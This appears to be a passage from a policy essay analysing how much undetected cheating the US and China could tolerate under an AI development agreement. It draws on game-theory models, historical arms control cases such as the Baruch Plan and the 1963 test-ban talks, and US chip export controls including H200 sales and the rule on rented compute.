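In the pacing equilibrium, when one company is ahead, the follower races while the leader waits. Only the most advanced company creates danger in this model, so the follower can catch up at full speed without adding to it, and its profits rise as it does. The leader waits at the safety level because it expects the follower to pace too once it catches up. If the leader expected the follower to keep racing, it would earn slightly more by racing at once. In one of the paper's examples, waiting for such a rival and then racing would earn the leader about 1.5 per cent less. If safety research is too far behind, the leader may race for a while before waiting, or never wait.

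This leader gives up the lead that the argument for tolerating some cheating depends on. Once the follower has caught up, each company relies on the other's restraint and has no margin if the other cheats.

### The lag before progress becomes visible

Because a new model usually stays hidden until its release, Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where each company sees its rival's progress only after a lag. A company that secretly races during the lag gains a lead of (1 − g) times the lag's length, and keeps that lead even if its rival starts racing as soon as it finds out. A longer lag therefore makes secret racing more tempting.

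The table applies their formula to the same example, with a discount rate of 3 and a constant disaster rate whenever the frontier is above the safety level.

| Disaster rate (per year) | Longest lag that allows pacing | Lead a company could gain in secret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | None | – |
| 0.6 | 1 month | 0.5 months |
| 0.75 | 3 months | 1.6 months |
| 0.9 | 7 months | 3.7 months |
| 1 or more | Any | No limit |

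The secret lead is measured in months of full-speed progress. At a disaster rate of 0.75, an agreement that could not last with a six-month lag could last if inspectors cut the lag to two months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag.

The companies can accept a longer lag when AI is more dangerous, because a disaster would hurt the cheater too. In Gan's game, though, a high risk of catastrophe can make cheating harder to deter, since the victim might not dare to restart the race. The risk of an accident also restrains a government only if that government believes the risk is high. If China thought the disaster rate was 0.4 and the United States thought it was 0.9, the United States could not count on China to hold back.

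Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. But in their analysis, players care only about profits, and an unreleased model creates no risk. A government's secret programme might never release a model but could still lose control of one.

### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

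Each player ran an imaginary company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the player further ahead at the end won a prize. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development might lose everything it had earned. The chance of this was at most 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, and reached that maximum only if the winner had chosen unsafe development in every round.

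Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would act more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that players' general attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied each other. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it (coefficient 0.640, p = 0.001).

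The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by 26 per cent, after adjusting for players' first-round choices (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). Without that adjustment, the reduction was 21 per cent and not statistically significant (−0.238, p = 0.113). On the larger estimate, a player who had a 50 per cent chance of choosing unsafe development when level would have a 57 per cent chance when one step behind and 43 per cent when one step ahead.

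But for players who had just chosen unsafe development while their opponent played safe, the estimates imply that each step ahead raised the odds of another unsafe choice by about 19 per cent. On average, winners also chose unsafe development more often than losers, probably because it was faster.

The paper's title therefore claims more than the results show. The paper acknowledges that these patterns came from exploratory analyses and that the associations do not prove that one choice caused the next. The experiment is also limited evidence about states, because the players were individuals in a short game. An unsafe choice could cause a setback only for the person who made it, so nobody had to consider the risk of a disaster that would harm both sides.

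### Accidents in a secret programme

The models differ on whether a programme that stays behind can cause a disaster. In Armstrong's model, only the winner can cause one, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, only the company at the frontier can. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, either side can.

This assumption matters a lot because the laggard may be much less careful than the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that when luck plays no part, the laggard's safety is 1 − e times the leader's, so with an enmity (e) of 0.8 it is a fifth as high. In the earlier example, an eight-month lead makes the leader completely safe, but the laggard's safety is still 20 per cent. The laggard's low safety does no harm in Armstrong's model because the laggard never finishes its AI. If the laggard did finish its AI and use it, the chance of disaster would be 80 per cent, and a longer lead would not reduce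 it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also examine a version in which the loser's carelessness adds to the risk. They find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's effect on safety grows relative to the winner's, because each state bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. If neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is 0.9 and both states affect safety equally, each chooses a level of safety 45 per cent lower than if only the winner affected safety (unless the cap on safety applies).

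The danger from a hidden AI programme that is still behind depends partly on what its researchers know about safety. If they used the leader's methods to repeat work it had already done safely, they might add little risk. But a secret team would be small and probably in a hurry, and it could not ask outsiders to check its work. The leader could reduce the danger by publishing its safety research, though some of it might also help the rival catch up.

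The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that this kind of accident can happen. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning such weapons but secretly kept developing them. Anthrax escaped from one of its laboratories in Sverdlovsk and, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, killed more than 100 people. The outbreak remained local because anthrax rarely spreads between people, but a contagious germ might have spread further. The virus behind the 1977–78 influenza epidemic probably also came from a laboratory.

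An AI accident might harm countries other than the one where it happens. Rendall and colleagues treat losing control of AI and being overtaken by a rival as separate dangers, because AI far more capable than people could endanger humanity whichever country built it. If they are right, the assumption that cheating harms the leader only by weakening its relative position is false for the most dangerous kinds of AI.

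If a secret programme had a 1 per cent chance each month of causing an accident that harms everyone (an invented figure), the chance of an accident would be 11 per cent over a year and 30 per cent over three years. In Gan's example, the leader that missed three years of cheating and still finished first would have faced that 30 per cent risk however far ahead it started.

Under Meyer's comparison, that leader might still prefer the agreement to having no agreement, because an open race in Gan's game has an assumed 40 per cent chance of catastrophe.

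The risk of an accident, however, limits how much time a long lead can give inspectors. If a government would accept at most a 10 per cent chance of an accident, it would have to find and stop the secret programme within about ten months. In the earlier example, a state with an eight-month lead had six months to respond, and one with an 11-month lead had a year. The accident limit would not affect the six-month deadline, but it would shorten the one-year deadline to about ten months, and a longer lead would not extend it.

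## Why tolerance need not rise with the lead

Apart from the risk of an accident, a state far ahead may have other reasons to tolerate less cheating than its lead allows, and a state that is behind may have reasons to tolerate some. These reasons depend on what each side wants from an agreement as well as on the size of the gap between them.

### When the lead is the prize

The inequality treats a lead as a safety margin, part of which a state can tolerate losing. A government might instead regard the lead as the goal of the competition.

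Daley considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without limiting what either could build. He thinks this could suit both countries if both expect to go on developing AI, neither expects a small temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, and the burden of an emergency effort to catch up outweighs the benefit of secrecy. A leader that expected a lasting monopoly would have no reason to give its rival advance notice of its training runs, however much the rival would welcome it.

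In the inequality, such a leader would have a large reserve, R. Suppose it always wants to keep all but two months of its lead, and its estimate of that lead could be three months too high. Its tolerance is then L − 3 − (L − 2), or minus one month, whether it is eight months ahead or 30. A longer lead would not raise its tolerance, because the amount it wants to keep would grow equally.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that a small lead in AI would let a state dominate its rivals. Dominance might require a large gap, such as having level-30 AI when the rival has level 15, whereas supporters of a race tend to assume that at some level of capability a lead of one level is enough. A large gap would be hard to open while the rival could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. It might open during an intelligence explosion, but such rapid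 progress would also make it more likely that no human controlled the winning system.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with a table of payoffs, though they say the order of the payoffs matters more than the exact numbers. At first, a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They then lower the payoff for both racing from 2 to 1, because racing makes catastrophes more likely, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a state that races alone may not achieve dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But a state still loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back (3 either way), and does better by racing if its rival races (1 rather than 0). Their case for restraint therefore depends more on a separate argument, that holding back makes a rival less likely to race.

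*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) gives another reason why wanting superiority need not rule out an agreement. Even officials who believe in nuclear superiority should want to get it as cheaply as possible, so they should like a deal that preserves it and saves money. This is a good argument if the leader wants to keep its present lead, but it is weaker if the leader hopes to turn its eight-month lead into a monopoly, because a freeze would deny it that chance.

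### Harm that does not depend on who is ahead

Some AI capabilities could do serious damage in the hands of a state that is well behind. Suppose that seven months ago the leader's models became capable enough to help people make a biological weapon, and that the rival is eight months behind. In the earlier example, a leader with this lead could tolerate a secret gain of three months, but here a gain of one month would give the rival the dangerous capability.

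If the leader advanced another 12 months while the rival made no progress, the inequality would allow a secret gain of 15 months (20 − 3 − 2), but the rival would still be one month from the dangerous level.

Cyberattacks raise the same problem. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) describe one case in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, in a section they say was largely written by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign. The group attacked about 30 targets and broke into roughly four. Because it used an American model, the case shows that a state can do damage without owning a leading model, but not how dangerous China's own models are.

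In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. AISI has estimated that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the leading models in hacking. A follower with that lag could do the same within months, however far the leader had advanced by then.

A lead is still useful here, because the leader can let defenders use its best model to repair software before others can attack it. A four-month lead gives defenders up to four months to make repairs. A lead would probably help less against a new disease, since factories would still have to make a vaccine and doctors would have to give it to people.

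These harms do not always reduce a leader's tolerance for undetected cheating to zero. In Meyer's comparison, the leader has to consider what the rival would do without an agreement, and a rival one month from a dangerous capability would probably soon reach it openly. The leader might therefore still prefer an imperfect agreement, but the length of its lead would have little to do with that choice.

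### The Baruch Plan

A long lead need not make a state relaxed about cheating. In 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, yet its government asked for something much stricter than light inspection.

In January of that year the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, which took advice from a group led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. In its March report, the committee concluded that ordinary inspection and policing would not be enough, according to the LessWrong post *you need to know about the baruch plan*. It proposed an international authority that would own and control all the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, including every uranium mine and enrichment plant (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

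Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented a modified version in June. The Soviet Union answered with its own plan a few days later. According to SIPRI, Soviet officials wanted states to disarm before discussing how to verify it, and saw inspection without disarmament as little better than espionage. American officials thought a promise to disarm was empty without adequate control. The talks had failed by the end of the year.

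The American demand makes more sense given what the plan would have left the United States with. Coe and Vaynman point out that an agreement to limit a technically proficient state to 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one that limits it to none, because a few hidden weapons matter much more when nobody else has any. Ten secret Soviet bombs would have left the United States well ahead if it had kept 50, but would have given the Soviet Union a monopoly if it had kept none. How much cheating a state can tolerate therefore depends on the lead it would still have once the agreement is in force.

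An AI agreement that froze both countries' models would preserve the leader's margin, at least at first. But the post on breakout time suggests that an agreement might have to make developers destroy their best models, which would remove some or all of that margin. A leader facing that loss might want inspection nearly as strict as Baruch's.

This does not explain why the United States wanted the controls to come first. It would have kept its bombs while inspectors were setting up, so it could have tolerated some Soviet cheating during that time.

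Part of the explanation may be that the government no longer expected the plan to succeed. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that the failure had more than enough causes, including conflicting interests around the world and growing mistrust since early 1945. They say that by mid-1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had. A government that expects a refusal loses little by asking for a great deal, so its demands are poor evidence of how much cheating it could have accepted.

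Influential Americans seriously considered giving up their nuclear monopoly, which also counts against the view that no leader would do so. But they may have had less to give up than the leader in AI would. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state can be sure of retaliating, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful.

### When the leader expects to win more

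In Gan's main example, each country gets half of the control over AI if they race openly, even though one starts six months ahead. The leader would probably win more than half. The table shows how a larger share for the leader changes the agreement, with all other inputs the same. The detection figures follow from Gan's payoffs.

| Leader's share of control in an open race | Chance of timely detection needed to deter the follower | Response window needed (months) | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
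|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 25% | 5.4 | 25.7 |
| 50% | 32% | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| 55% | 38% | 8.9 | 10.8 |
| 60% | 43% | 11.2 | 2.9 |

When the leader's share is 60 per cent, the follower gets 2.14 if both pause and 0.76 if both race, compared with 2.5 and 1.0 when the shares are equal. Successful cheating is still worth 3.2, because it would give the follower complete control. The follower therefore gains more if its cheating succeeds (1.06 instead of 0.7) and loses less if inspectors catch it (1.38 instead of 1.5). It is also willing to spend less on monitoring, because the agreement is worth less to it. Its catch-up time is 12 months at the start of the pause and soon falls below the 11.2 months that the agreement needs.

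In this game the leader gains more from an agreement than the follower does, 1.62 against 1.38, although people often assume that the leader gains least. Gan assumes that the leader keeps its 60 per cent share during the pause, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe, which the agreement makes less likely.

The result changes if the agreement lets the follower catch up. Suppose the leader would have won 60 per cent in a race, but the two countries end up with equal shares under the agreement. The leader's gain then falls to 1.26 and the follower's rises to 1.74. By Gan's formulas, cooperation would last until about month 17 instead of month 2.9, provided the follower still had 12 months to respond if the leader cheated. The leader would thus be giving up some of its advantage in exchange for the follower's compliance.

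A wider lead gives the leader more time to respond, because the rival has further to go, but it may also raise the leader's expected share of control, which would weaken the rival's reason to comply. Gan's model does not link the two effects, and nobody knows how a lead in months translates into a share of control. In the simple version of the catch-up formula, doubling the lead from six to 12 months adds about four months to the catch-up time. If the longer lead also raised the leader's share from 50 to 60 per cent, the response window needed would grow by about four months too, cancelling the gain. If it raised the share to 65 per cent, the agreement would be harder to sustain than before.

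A very unequal race would also make it harder to deter the leader. Suppose the leader would win 70 per cent of control. Under Gan's payoffs, a follower that catches the leader cheating gets 0.52 for resuming the race and 0.6 for staying paused, so it would stay paused. The leader could predict this, so inspections would not deter it, however good they were. The follower's threat to restart is believable only if it expects to win more than a third of control.

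### What the lagging state could accept

Under the inequality, a lagging state can tolerate no cheating. But it might expect to do badly without an agreement, which could make it more willing to accept some.

Suppose a state is eight months behind the leader and expects to remain so in an open race. An agreement pauses the development of stronger models but lets the state study the leader's published research, which would narrow the gap to three months by the end of the pause if the leader complied. If the leader secretly advances by five months, the gap is still eight months. The leader has cheated, but the lagging state is no further behind than it would have been without the agreement.

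The lagging state could tolerate much less undetected cheating if the leader's secret advance might be decisive. If a 12-month lead is decisive and the leader's lead shrinks from eight months to three during the pause, the leader would need to gain only four more months at the start but nine by the end. The lagging state would therefore be in most danger before it had begun to catch up.

The lagging state also has to consider what inspectors would learn about it. In the model Coe and Vaynman use, an agreement requires monitoring that reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much about the inspected state's weaknesses that the other side would rather exploit them than keep the agreement.

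If monitoring did not expose any weaknesses, the two sides could always make a deal, even if one could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. Inspectors with unlimited access would notice cheating immediately, so the victim would be in the same position as if there had been no agreement. Until then, both sides would have saved the cost of an arms race. Neither side would therefore need a lead to make cheating tolerable.

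In practice, monitoring exposes weaknesses. Suppose the leader needs a 60 per cent chance of detecting a violation, but the access that its rival can safely allow gives only 40 per cent, so no agreement is possible. If the leader moves further ahead, it may be satisfied with 50 per cent. But the rival is now weaker and has more to hide, so it may allow only enough access for a 30 per cent chance. The longer lead has made the leader more tolerant without bringing an agreement any closer.

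Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several periods. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would show how weak its forces were. Iraq suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Inspectors could therefore never show that the programmes had ended for good, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. A lagging state that hides its weakness can look much like one that is cheating.

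AI inspections would also reveal more than inspectors needed to know. Daley says that a monitor checking the size of a training run might learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. A country with few chips might particularly want to hide that. Daley wants monitoring systems to reveal only whether a state has complied, and to let that state verify what inspectors have collected. He says it is still conjecture whether this could work against a hostile government.

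Inspection is also riskier for a state that keeps more secrets in the places inspectors would visit. Coe and Vaynman contrast a country that has a free press and privately owned sites with one where the government controls the press and the army runs the sites. China is closer to the second description than the United States is, although private companies do much of the AI development in both countries. If the United States demanded more access because China was secretive, that secrecy would also make the access harder for China to grant.

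### Whom a freeze would favour

Critics of AI arms control disagree about which country would benefit from it. Dodge and Hochberg think China would. They argue that China supports international rules because it intends to cheat and because it is behind in both models and hardware, so it would benefit if everyone else slowed down while it tried to speed up.

They support the charge of cheating mainly with China's record on trade agreements and with German and Soviet violations of earlier arms treaties. None of this shows what China would do under an AI agreement. The argument from China's position also depends on the charge of cheating, because a freeze that both countries obeyed would leave China behind unless the terms let it catch up.

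Others suspect that the United States would use an agreement to stay ahead. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an American defence website, the United States has consistently pushed for nuclear treaties that lock in its advantages. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman expects China to see an AI agreement that preserved a decisive American lead as containment by technological means.

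Friedman sees the opposite problem in Plan A. It offers China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier, and he thinks Washington would be least likely to accept these terms. According to Friedman, the people who proposed it individually give it a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and estimate a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years.

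An agreement that lets China catch up does not lock in American superiority, so the two objections apply to different terms, and some terms in between might suit both countries. In the version of Gan's game where the countries share control equally under the agreement, both do better than in a race, even though the leader gives up some of its share. This is partly because the chance of catastrophe in the game is 40 per cent in a race but only 10 per cent under the agreement.

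If the leader thinks racing is less dangerous, there may be no such terms. A leader that expected to win 80 per cent of control, and put the chance of catastrophe in a race at 20 per cent, would get 2.56 from racing and 2.5 from an agreement with equal shares. It would refuse that agreement even if cheating were impossible, so better inspection would not help. Friedman makes this point when he says that verification cannot make a deal acceptable if one side objects to how it divides the benefits.

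He recommends starting with smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines, notifications and joint tests for specific catastrophic capabilities. The tests would address harms that a lagging model can do, and the two countries could run them without first agreeing who should be ahead.

### Who decides how much uncertainty is acceptable

Even a leader that wants an agreement and has a large margin may demand more inspection than it needs. Daley draws on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's work on the history of nuclear verification to point out that scientists can estimate how often instruments will miss a violation or raise a false alarm, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

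Science did little to settle the choice between three and seven inspections a year in the 1963 test-ban talks. Suppose that instruments recorded 100 suspicious tremors a year and inspectors chose which ones to investigate at random (real inspectors would have done better). They would have a 3 per cent chance of catching a single secret test with three inspections and a 7 per cent chance with seven. If there were ten secret tests, the chance of catching at least one would be 27 per cent with three inspections and 53 per cent with seven. Neither three nor seven inspections would be likely to catch a single test, and whether seven is enough against ten tests depends on how much harm those tests would do.

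The United States wanted more inspections than the Soviet Union, although it had learned two years earlier that it had ten times as many intercontinental missiles. If a lead let a state tolerate more cheating, the United States would be expected to want fewer. But the inspections also offered opportunities for espionage, which gave the Soviet Union a reason to want fewer and the United States a reason to want more. The number each side wanted therefore does not measure how much cheating it could have survived.

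American opponents of a ban also exploited a real technical problem. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. How well this would work depended on the local geology, whether the cavity would contain the explosion and what other traces the digging would leave. Opponents assumed conditions that favoured the cheater and argued that any remaining chance of evasion was reason enough to reject a ban. Supporters stressed how difficult such cheating would be and the consequences of getting caught. Both sides made technical claims, but the evidence did not settle how much risk of evasion was acceptable.

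Daley expects the same argument over limits on AI training. Governments would have to decide how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to find, how quickly, and with what probability. A government with a long lead would have good grounds to dismiss objections about small violations, but the lead would not make critics drop them, as Senator Jackson's campaign over SALT I showed.

Daley suggests the two countries test monitoring methods together before their negotiating positions harden. An international group of scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, developing and trying out methods later used in the 1996 treaty. Their work took two decades, but Daley thinks an equivalent group for AI would have to work in short cycles and revise its conclusions as the technology changed.

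## Chip export controls as a way to keep the margin

A government can try to lengthen its lead. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. If the controls work, they could raise American tolerance for undetected cheating in two ways. They would slow China's open progress, which would increase the lead, L, in the inequality. They would also shrink China's stock of chips, which would reduce G, the largest secret gain, because China would have fewer chips to hide.

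A secret cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would take up 5 per cent of China's estimated stock of two million. If China had only one million, the same cluster would take up 10 per cent and would be harder to set up without disrupting ordinary AI work.

### Licensed sales of the H200

Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, dates the first controls on chipmaking equipment for China to 2019. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States, which had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The government restricted exports of AI chips the next month and tightened the rules in each of the following three years. In January 2025 it also capped exports of computing power to most of the world, but the Trump administration never enforced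 the caps.

Trump partly reversed the policy in December 2025 by allowing approved Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, a chip about as fast as the H100 and two generations behind Nvidia's newest. A rule published in January 2026 capped exports to China at half the quantity sold to American customers, and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing and a 25 per cent tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

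In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing let in the first deliveries in August but required companies to keep most of their allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland.

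By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and another 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

### The rule on rented chips

Chinese companies could also get round the controls by renting chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had advised that providing computing power was a service its rules did not cover, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips rented in Thailand.

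BIS (2026) tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". TechCrunch calculated that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count as one, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a training run across them. The rule also covers anyone who trains models on behalf of a Chinese company.

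A cluster of 750 H100s running at 40 per cent of maximum speed would take about 53 years to perform the training computation Epoch estimates for Grok 4, but only 39 days to reach the cap of 10²⁴ calculations in MIRI's draft treaty. The 750-chip threshold therefore makes sense for keeping a lead over China, but it would not prevent the small training runs that MIRI worries about.

As of early December 2026, the rule is in force but not final, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February, to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now generally need a licence too. Nvidia may still apply to sell H200s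 to China, but the US government has never approved sales of the more advanced Blackwell chips there.

These restrictions may not last. WilmerHale notes that BIS previously lobbied for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority to regulate such access. Congress has not passed one, so a court might disagree with the agency's new position. Trump has also suggested that the United States could sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

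### The case for a longer lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped chip smuggling and prevented Chinese developers from renting chips abroad or distilling American models. If an American company released a much more capable model in 2028, China would then have nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic thinks a close race would discourage companies and governments from taking precautions. It also expects talks with China about AI safety to go best when the American advantage is large.

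IFP makes a similar case but says more about how to use the time. It estimates that the United States now leads by about eight months and might lead by more than two years with the best policies. American companies could then move some of their chips from automated AI research to safety and security work without losing the lead. If the possible error and reserve are the same as in the earlier example, a state with a 24-month lead could tolerate a secret gain of 19 months instead of three.

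IFP's best case looks optimistic. IFP expects tighter chip controls to add "several months" to the lead, and cites an industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven. Those seven months would extend the eight-month lead to about 15, so chip controls and other measures would have to add at least nine more to reach the best case.

The idea of using a lead to slow down received more attention in September 2026, when Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Gan cites the essay when describing a common objection to such proposals, that a government may lose its lead to a foreign programme if it restrains its own companies. A longer lead partly addresses this objection, because the government could restrain its companies for longer before the rival caught up.

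Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls. It competes with Chinese developers, and IFP says that because chips are scarce, every one sold to China leaves fewer for American buyers. Anthropic also wants democracies to use their lead to set the rules for AI. A government that shared this aim might want to keep nearly all of a longer lead, and could then tolerate little more undetected cheating than before.

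### How many chips get through

IFP estimates that the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but that the American advantage in the chips each side can use is only about tenfold. For every 100 units that the American side produces, China produces one or two but can use ten. By this rough calculation, 80 to 90 per cent of the compute available to China comes from outside. IFP names four routes:

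- sales that the US government licenses
- smuggling
- foreign factories that make chips for Chinese front companies
- rented chips in other countries

One of the few firm figures on chip smuggling comes from a court case. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Assuming a price of $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be about 62,500 chips, or 3 per cent of China's stock. Even that small share, housed in one secret data centre, could match the estimated training compute of Grok 4 in less than eight months.

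Rental was probably a much larger route than licensed sales. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might reduce Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is about five or six times Nvidia's licensed sales to China, which were $2.4 billion in the quarter to late October, or $9.6 billion a year at that rate. The comparison is loose because the rule also affects customers who do not rent to Chinese companies. Nvidia expects no loss because other buyers are waiting for the chips.

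China's own production is growing quickly from a low base. In testimony to Congress in April, Chan (2026) said that Chinese companies supplied 41 per cent of the AI chips sold in China in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of that market. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026, and its rival Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000. Chinese manufacturers aim to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years.

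Counting chips overstates Chinese production, because each Chinese chip is less powerful than Nvidia's best. An analysis cited by Anthropic found that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow over that period. If Nvidia's output tripled in 2027, for example, Huawei's could grow by half and still fall from 4 to 2 per cent of Nvidia's.

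The table compares these estimates with two calculations of how H200 sales could affect the American advantage. Both calculations start with a tenfold advantage and a Chinese stock of two million H100-equivalents, and keep the American stock constant.

| What is compared | American advantage |
|---|---|
| Production of computing power (IFP) | 50 to 100 times |
| Nvidia's output compared with Huawei's, 2026 (Anthropic) | 25 times |
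| Nvidia's output compared with Huawei's, 2027 (Anthropic) | 50 times |
| Compute each country can use now (IFP) | About 10 times |
| The same, if the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong entered China | 7.7 times |
| The same, if ten approved buyers each brought in 100,000 H200s | 6.7 times |
| The same, with much tighter controls (IFP) | Well over 100 times |
| The same, with tighter controls on access (study cited by Anthropic) | About 11 times |

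The last two estimates differ by a factor of about ten. IFP assumes tighter controls on chipmaking equipment as well as on chips, which could explain part of the difference. But if a government expected a hundredfold advantage and got an elevenfold one, its lead would be barely larger than the one IFP thinks it has today.

### What a ratio is worth in months

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much lead a compute advantage buys. Suppose that both countries know the same algorithms and always use the same share of their chips for their largest training runs. Egan reports that the compute needed for a given ability halves about every eight months, a fall by a factor of 2.8 a year. If each country's compute also grows by 3.3 times a year, the rate Epoch found for the world, each can train models as if its compute had grown 9.3 times. The country with less compute is then behind by

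**lag in months = 12 × ln(compute ratio) / ln(9.3)**

A tenfold disadvantage puts the rival about 12 months behind, and a hundredfold disadvantage about 25. Letting in 600,000 H200s would shorten the lag by 1.4 months, and a million would shorten it by 2.2.

The actual lag is shorter than 12 months. CAISI's two estimates for 2026 were eight and six months. Copying could explain the difference, or Chinese companies might use more of their chips for training. The model is therefore better for comparing policies than for predicting the lead. Further controls also bring diminishing returns in the model, because each extra month of lead requires the compute ratio to rise by about a fifth.

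### Fewer chips or less copying

Chip controls mainly slow the follower's own research. Other policies, such as protecting model weights and preventing distillation, reduce what the follower can copy. Gan compares the two kinds of policy in the main example, which has a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time.

Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to the catch-up time, and halving diffusion adds 2.9 months. A leader that paused on its own could stay paused for 12 months before losing its lead if it did neither, 13.4 months if it halved the growth of the follower's research capacity, and 15.2 months if it halved diffusion.

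The two changes are not equivalent, so this does not show that copying matters more. Halving diffusion takes effect immediately, while halving growth has no effect on the first day because the follower still has all its chips. Gan finds that a 10 per cent cut to either the follower's own research or its diffusion adds about 0.6 months.

The two gains are equal only when the catch-up time is twice the lead. The gain from slowing the follower's own research is proportional to the lead, and the gain from slowing diffusion is proportional to the catch-up time minus the lead. If the lead were eight months and the catch-up time still 12, a 10 per cent cut in the follower's own research would add about 0.8 months, and the same cut in diffusion about 0.4. If the lead were four months, the figures would be reversed. Chip controls therefore help most against a rival that does much of its own research.

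The order also changes during a long agreement. Gan's equations give the following catch-up times for followers that start cheating on different dates.

| Follower starts cheating | No new policy | Growth of research capacity halved | Diffusion halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the pause | 12.0 months | 13.3 months | 14.9 months |
| After one year | 8.6 months | 11.3 months | 10.3 months |
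| After two years | 5.7 months | 9.4 months | 6.5 months |

After two years, slower chip growth adds 3.7 months to the time the follower needs to catch up, while less copying adds only 0.8. Limiting copying matters less by then because the follower relies mostly on the chips it has accumulated. With its chip growth halved, the follower would still need more than seven months to catch up at the end of a three-year pause, which is above the critical window of 6.89 months. The example assumes that the controls halve growth for the whole period, which is a demanding assumption given how often the rules have changed.

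The results suggest giving priority to protection against copying before an agreement, since it would help at once, and to chip controls during one, since they would help it last. IFP says that small models learn less from distillation than large ones do, so a developer with fewer chips would also gain less from copying. Gan's model omits this effect.

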